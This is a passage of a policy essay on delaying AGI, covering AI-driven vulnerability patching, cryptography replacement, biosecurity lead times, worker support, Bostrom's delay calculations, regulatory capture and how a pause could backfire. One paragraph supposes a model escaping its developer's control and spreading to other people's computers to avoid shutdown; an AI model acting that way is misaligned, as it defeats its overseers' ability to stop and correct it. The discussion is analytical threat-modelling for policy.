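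The evidence for the other outages is weaker. Senator Mark Warner saw "good reason to believe" that they were side effects of attempts to make systems safer. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Anne Neuberger, a former national security official, suspected the same of the NSA's. But Microsoft traced its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. Officials called the incidents unrelated. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of neglected maintenance. Neglect and hurried patching are compatible explanations, since old and neglected systems are the most likely to break when patched in a hurry.

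Waiting to install updates isn't safe either. Clients of the insurance company Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). Two fortnights are too few to establish a trend, and the figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI. Organisations that can test an update on a copy of their systems, and undo it quickly, can install it sooner with less risk. Building that capacity takes money and staff, but organisations can do it without knowing which flaw will come next.

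### Replacing weak cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their unreleased models had helped researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so a patch isn't enough, and everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to different ones. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

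The replacements already exist because people were preparing for quantum computers. A large one could break much of today's encryption, so in 2016 the US standards institute NIST began searching for methods that would resist it. NIST published the first standards in 2024. They rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the new findings don't affect them. If NIST had waited for AI to find a weakness, the replacements might have been eight years away.

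Installing the new encryption methods is the slow part. A draft NIST plan from 2024 would have phased out the older methods by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years, but now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. Banks, hospitals and factories with old equipment will probably need longer. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded and might decrypt later.

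The US government also tried to slow the research itself, as VandeHei (2026) revealed in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. According to the copy of the article that the LessWrong user interstice (2026) posted, the companies had not cracked encryption but told officials that they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them paused.

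A pause like this gives defenders time, but only until someone else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, opposes slowing such research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her view conflicts less with a pause if companies keep looking for weaknesses but tell only the people who must fix them. The government seems to have used the months of secrecy partly to prepare its public warning of 2 December, which came sooner than the companies expected.

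### Biological threats

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Fist and colleagues explain that attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply much faster than the factories, stockpiles and equipment that defenders mostly lack. An attack is also cheaper and quicker to prepare than a defence.

It isn't certain that AI helps novices make biological weapons. Toner thought this buffer had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats. Yet according to Fist and colleagues, the measured effect was still not significant in mid-2025. Models have since improved on every biology benchmark, including tests of laboratory know-how. Because defences are this slow to build, waiting for a clear result would use up much of the time available to build them.

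Fist and colleagues want a law that makes companies screen synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. They would spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that sequences genetic material from travellers, clinics and wastewater. They also recommend stockpiling respirators and medicines, keeping vaccine factories ready to start, promising to buy drugs that work against many viruses, and testing ways to clean indoor air, such as a form of ultraviolet light. Respirators and clean air have the advantage of protecting against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet.

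Judging by past efforts, some of this would probably take between about a year and a decade. The US Centers for Disease Control began its wastewater monitoring network in September 2020 and took about a year and a half to reach several hundred sites. The first Covid vaccine received US authorisation 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and most people waited months more for a dose. Developing a new drug commonly takes about a decade.

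### Support for displaced workers

Workers who lose their jobs to AI need an income first and new work later, and governments are much faster at providing the income. In March 2020, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits within weeks of the first lockdowns. But many states ran their payments on decades-old computer systems, and some people waited months. Governments could replace those systems now. They could also pass laws in advance that raise benefits automatically when unemployment rises, so that nobody has to forecast which jobs AI will replace and when.

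Retraining does require such a forecast. A two-year course is wasted if AI can do the new job before the student graduates. Retraining's record in America is not encouraging even for slower changes. From 1962, a federal programme retrained workers who had lost their jobs to imports. Studies differed on how much it raised their earnings, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

Delay helps workers even if nobody prepares, because people retire. Suppose AI cuts the demand for an occupation by a quarter and 3% of its workers retire each year. If the change takes ten years, employers can stop hiring and let retirement shrink the workforce by 26%. If it takes two years, retirement shrinks the workforce by only 6%, and employers dismiss about 19% of the original workers. A slower takeoff would protect many people that no retraining scheme could reach in time, though young people would still find fewer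 jobs.

### What could be ready in time

The table compares these measures, along with two larger software projects that Fist and colleagues recommend. One would use frontier AI to patch critical open-source code throughout the economy. The other would use AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of memory errors. Lead times without a named source are rough estimates based on the past efforts described above.

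| Measure | Realistic lead time and source | Depends on knowing when AGI comes? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious open-source flaw | Two weeks on average (Anthropic), then weeks or more until users install the patch | No |
| National effort to patch critical open-source code | Three years (Fist and colleagues) | No |
| Translating critical code into Rust | Before 2030, so up to about three years (Fist and colleagues) | No, but a near date favours patching first |
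| Replacing weak cryptography | Mid-2027 for two AI companies (OpenAI), up to 2035 elsewhere under NIST's 2024 draft | No |
| Screening DNA orders | One to two years, if a law takes as long as recent state AI laws | No |
| Early warning of new pathogens | About 18 months, judging by the wastewater network | No |
| A vaccine against a new virus | 11 months to authorisation, as in 2020, plus production | No |
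| New broad-spectrum antivirals | About ten years, as for other drugs | Partly, since a near date favours stockpiling what exists |
| Emergency income for displaced workers | Weeks to months, as in 2020 | No, if unemployment triggers it |
| Retraining | One to two years for each worker | Yes |

Most of these measures are worth having whenever AGI arrives, because they also help against ordinary hackers, natural epidemics or recessions. The date matters more for deciding which to do first. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 should pay maintainers and buy respirators before funding new antivirals. An eight-month buffer is too short for every measure except individual patches and emergency payments, so governments and companies have to start before the danger is obvious.

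### Resilience first, and its limits

Some researchers think this kind of work should be at the centre of AI policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will.

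Kapoor and colleagues want to reform today's professions and institutions. If AI finds new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, for instance, they would ask how to make trials faster. They place their view between two others. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's fiercest critics share that assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and try to protect them. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

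Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades. It warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology that people can control. The Knight First Amendment Institute has published a related argument that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium.

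Glasswing supports part of their case. AI made finding flaws many times faster, and the speed of fixing them then depended on human work. But the same evidence also shows a weakness in their case, because slow institutions hold back defenders more than attackers. A maintainer has to check a report, write a patch and persuade millions of people to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw and doesn't need anyone's permission. The benefits of AI may well take decades to spread through hospitals and offices, but hacking ability seems to spread in well under a year.

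Resilience also works best when the defenders have better AI than the attackers. Toner thinks this can help to some extent, as when a frontier model protects software against hackers using an older one. She doubts adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and is much less hopeful about AI smarter than people. Although humans have long dealt with the misuse of dangerous tools, they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects the calmer view of AI is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

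There may be no buffer if a model escapes its own developer's control, because the danger begins with the first such model, possibly while only the company is using it, and no stronger AI exists to defend anyone. Lawfare notes that some of the most serious future risks may come from this internal use. Of the delays considered so far, only those that restrict development give people more time before the danger begins.

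Fist and colleagues see resilience as a way to delay the need for such restrictions, since a society with secure software could tolerate more capable AI before it had to slow down. That seems right for misuse by criminals. Secure software would probably not be enough against a rogue superintelligence, but it could make a less capable runaway model easier to stop. Such a model would need to run on other people's computers, and every machine it failed to break into would give its developer more time to notice and shut it down.

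## What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day while researchers and governments prepare for AGI. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He thinks developing it is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. His calculations count only the interests of people alive today.

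### The life-expectancy argument

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would permanently give everyone the health of a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At that rate they would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy when

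(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. To find out whether a delay is worthwhile, Bostrom lets the risk fall over time. Let *p* be the risk at the time of launch, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before it (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the launch comes after *t* years, people can expect to live another

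(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁

years. The part before the plus sign is the time they live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Differentiating this with respect to *t* shows that waiting longer pays as long as *p* falls each year by more than

*m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. Dying forfeits the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so that chance is multiplied by 1 − *p*. The small term *m*₁ is the extra year of ordinary life, as a share of 1,400. At a risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk by more than 1.9 percentage points a year. The threshold is 2.3 points at a risk of 5% and 1.2 points at 50%.

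### How long to wait

The table gives the best delay in Bostrom's calculations for several starting risks. A yearly fall of 10% means that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each column to the right of "Life expectancy only" adds one assumption to those in the column before it.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Life expectancy only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good afterwards | Mild risk aversion |
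|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None | None | 4 days |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
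| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

If the starting risk is only 1%, launching at once is nearly always best. Waits should also be short when safety research moves very fast, because the work is soon done. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

Discounting means valuing a year of life less the further away it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years of ordinary life are worth 18. With discounting, launching beats never launching only if the risk is below 44%, compared with 97% without it. For the 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting therefore lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years.

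Risk aversion makes less difference because Bostrom assumes only a little of it, based on studies of how people value extra years of life. Without discounting, that much risk aversion would lower the 97% limit to about 93%. With all the assumptions in the table, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year is still 21% at launch, even after the best wait.

Many of the waits that Bostrom's argument supports are longer than the year or so by which the United States could probably delay AGI alone, though the argument is often read as a case for speed. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 75% risk and Gan's assumed rate of safety progress, which removes about 64% of the danger each year, would want to wait three to four years. By the same method, someone who thinks the risk is 5% and falling slowly should oppose any delay.

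### The model's assumptions

The 97% limit depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. People might get some of the extra years without superintelligence. Bostrom writes that if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people would live to see it. Weaker AI could contribute to such a breakthrough, so a rule that holds back only the most capable models would lead to fewer deaths than a halt to all AI research.

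The model's death rate is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies more than 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75% of the world's population, since most people alive today will die decades from now. At the real rate, a 20% risk has to fall by only about half a percentage point a year to make waiting worthwhile. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is roughly ten years instead of eight months.

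Old and young people also have conflicting interests, which the average doesn't show. A person of about 85 in a rich country has roughly a 10% chance of dying within a year. If launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting benefits that person only if the risk falls by almost eight percentage points a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, and so loses nothing by waiting a few years. Bostrom notes that sick and poor people also have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay.

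Assuming steady safety progress is also a simplification. In Bostrom's two-phase version, progress jumps once AGI exists, so it is better to save most of the delay until then. If progress stopped altogether, waiting would be pointless unless the risk was so high that launching was never worthwhile.

### Whose lives count

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk can also be read as the expected share of people who die. Judged by average life expectancy, killing 96% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would then be an improvement. Hardly anyone would agree, so that measure must leave out something important.

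In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation ignores what people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom told commenters on LessWrong that working out what is at stake can inform the choice, whoever makes it.

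Another commenter there argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he considers this only one part of a plausible moral view, not the correct view, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. A reader who agreed with him cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. These points show that people care less about future generations than about those alive now, but the model gives future generations no weight.

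Giving future people full weight changes the answer greatly. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that people could settle other galaxies and live there for billions of years. A delay of 10 million years would lose about 1% of a billion-year future, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom also wrote in 2003 that people who care only about existing lives should put more emphasis on speed, an argument his recent paper develops.

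A delay of millions of years would make sense only if nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against these other dangers. If they have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should keep waiting while a 20% risk from AI falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. If the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 29 years. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole, which is a reason not to leave the decision to company executives.

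The argument for long delays also assumes that a future run by misaligned AI would be worth little. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this doesn't follow from utilitarianism alone. A utilitarian would also have to assume, for example, that such AI would have no conscious experiences that matter or would cause great suffering.

### Lost treatments and growth

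Even if superintelligence never abolished ageing, a delay would postpone ordinary medical and economic gains. If AGI raised the world's economic growth from 3% to 10% a year, a one-year delay would leave the world about 6% poorer in each later year than it would have been without the delay, until growth slowed again. At today's level of output, that is more than $6 trillion a year. Nobody knows whether AGI would raise growth that much, and the loss would be smaller if AI spread slowly, as some sceptics expect.

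The loss also depends on what a rule restricts. A ban on releasing finished models immediately takes useful products away from customers but lets companies keep using those models to develop better ones. A cap on research compute slows the next generation and leaves existing models on sale, possibly with more chips to run them. For the same delay to AGI, patients and businesses should therefore lose less under the cap. Customers would lose more under some safety plans, such as the one in Gan's model that leaves them without service for 30 months.

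### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its regulator for its own benefit, often to keep competitors out. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, makes this charge against Amodei's November proposals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks calls the required assessments and audits "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, and says the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models businesses use.

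Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million but only 0.1% of the revenue of one that earns $20 billion. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, cites a precedent from aviation, the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which did not approve a single new major airline in 40 years. The column notes that Amodei's September essay asks for audits but not for product liability, which would cost companies more if their products did more harm. It also objects that some of Anthropic's investors fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. These connections are good reasons to examine the proposals carefully, but they don't show that the rules would hurt start-ups.

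Anthropic answers that its proposals spare small companies. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that when Sacks made a similar charge in 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. The revenue and research spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of the companies Sacks worries about, but not a challenger that has just crossed a threshold. The exemption also leaves a safety gap, because people can download small models and customise them until few safeguards remain.

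Some rules protect large companies more than other rules do. Requiring every new company to obtain a licence keeps competitors out. A cap on the leading companies' research lets smaller rivals catch up, just as a slowdown in America would help China. But if the cap also applies to every company that reaches the frontier, rivals can catch up with the leaders but not easily overtake them.

Sacks also doubts that companies need a law. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his September challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote, people would know their real aim was regulatory capture. Both companies have since accepted short delays, which counts in their favour, but each fears that its rivals would overtake it during a longer one. Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust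 law to form a cartel, but they will still fear being overtaken unless there is an agreement or a law.

A slow regulator could also impose delays nobody intended. Sacks compares advance testing to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where American drivers queue for licences, and warns that China will win while models wait (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). The wait would depend on staffing and on how many models the law covers. Epoch AI's projections from 2025 imply nearly 60 new models a year trained with more than 10²⁶ operations between 2027 and 2030. If one team needed a month to test a model, five teams could keep up, but the American testing centre would struggle to provide them on its present budget.

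### Power in the regulator's hands

An agency with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it to stop models the government dislikes. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks predicts that a federal AI department would make companies remove what officials consider misinformation before it approved their models, and that this would end in "a surveillance and censorship state". According to the same report, Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants one agency that can inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns, and a bipartisan House bill would let the secretary of homeland security suspend AI products.

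The Commerce Department needed no new agency to shut down two Anthropic models in June. Its order covered only foreigners' access, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specific reasons. Sacks defended the administration the next day. A law could make such orders harder to abuse by requiring published criteria and letting companies appeal. Before the election, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.

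A post by someone at Anthropic, archived by The Code, compares good regulation to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect the weak better than mob justice does. The comparison works only if the regulator is as independent as a court. An agency whose head the president can dismiss at will would concentrate power. This is a smaller danger than the police state that some critics expect from a permanent ban, but it could arrive much sooner.

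### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm apart from delaying AI's benefits. A rule can be worded to reduce ten of these dangers. Most of the remedies in the table come from proposals and evidence discussed earlier, and none are Bostrom's.

| How a pause could backfire | What could reduce the danger |
|---|---|
| It comes too early, seems pointless and makes people refuse a later one | Start with a mild trial slowdown |
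| Bad rules create paperwork and slow useful products without reducing risk | Let the agency drop requirements that achieve nothing |
| Work moves to less careful companies or countries, or goes underground | Slow down by less than the country's lead, and seek agreements |
| An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military | Cover military projects too |
| Countries cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating | Pay for enough monitoring, and agree on how to settle disputes |
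| A recession makes people pessimistic and more willing to fight over resources | Keep existing models on sale |
| The world spends longer exposed to dangers that better AI could reduce | Give defenders early access to the best models |
| Enforcement creates a powerful system of control | Require published criteria and allow appeals to courts |
| Chips and methods accumulate, and progress leaps when the pause ends | Limit the growth of compute, and lift restrictions gradually |
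| A short pause turns into a permanent ban | Set an expiry date, or clear conditions for ending it |

The other four dangers come from the politics around a pause. If people call for a pause, none happens, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to warnings. A campaign can also alert governments to AI's military value, drive some supporters to extremism or violence, or lead AI companies to close ranks and sideline safety researchers. But Bostrom notes that even a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research.

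Whether work moves elsewhere also depends on what other countries want. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two self-interested states that can each pause or continue. A state does better by pausing if the risk of catastrophe is above a threshold, which depends partly on the gap between the two states. The paper's example uses a 15% risk. A government might therefore share evidence of danger with its rivals to persuade them that slowing down is in their own interest. But a rival that considers AI safe would use the government's pause to catch up.

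Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead over competitors. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends by itself when one of them catches up, so it can last only months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and lasting too long. A worldwide ban could cover military projects everywhere, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left to continue the work.

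Some of the remedies conflict. Inspectors who check military laboratories need more intrusive powers than those who visit only companies, and governments will resist letting rivals in. Early access to the best models helps defenders only if somebody keeps building better ones, which a full pause forbids. An expiry date prevents a permanent ban, but it also lets one bad year end a pause before the safety research is finished, much as high petrol prices ended the offshore drilling ban in 2008.
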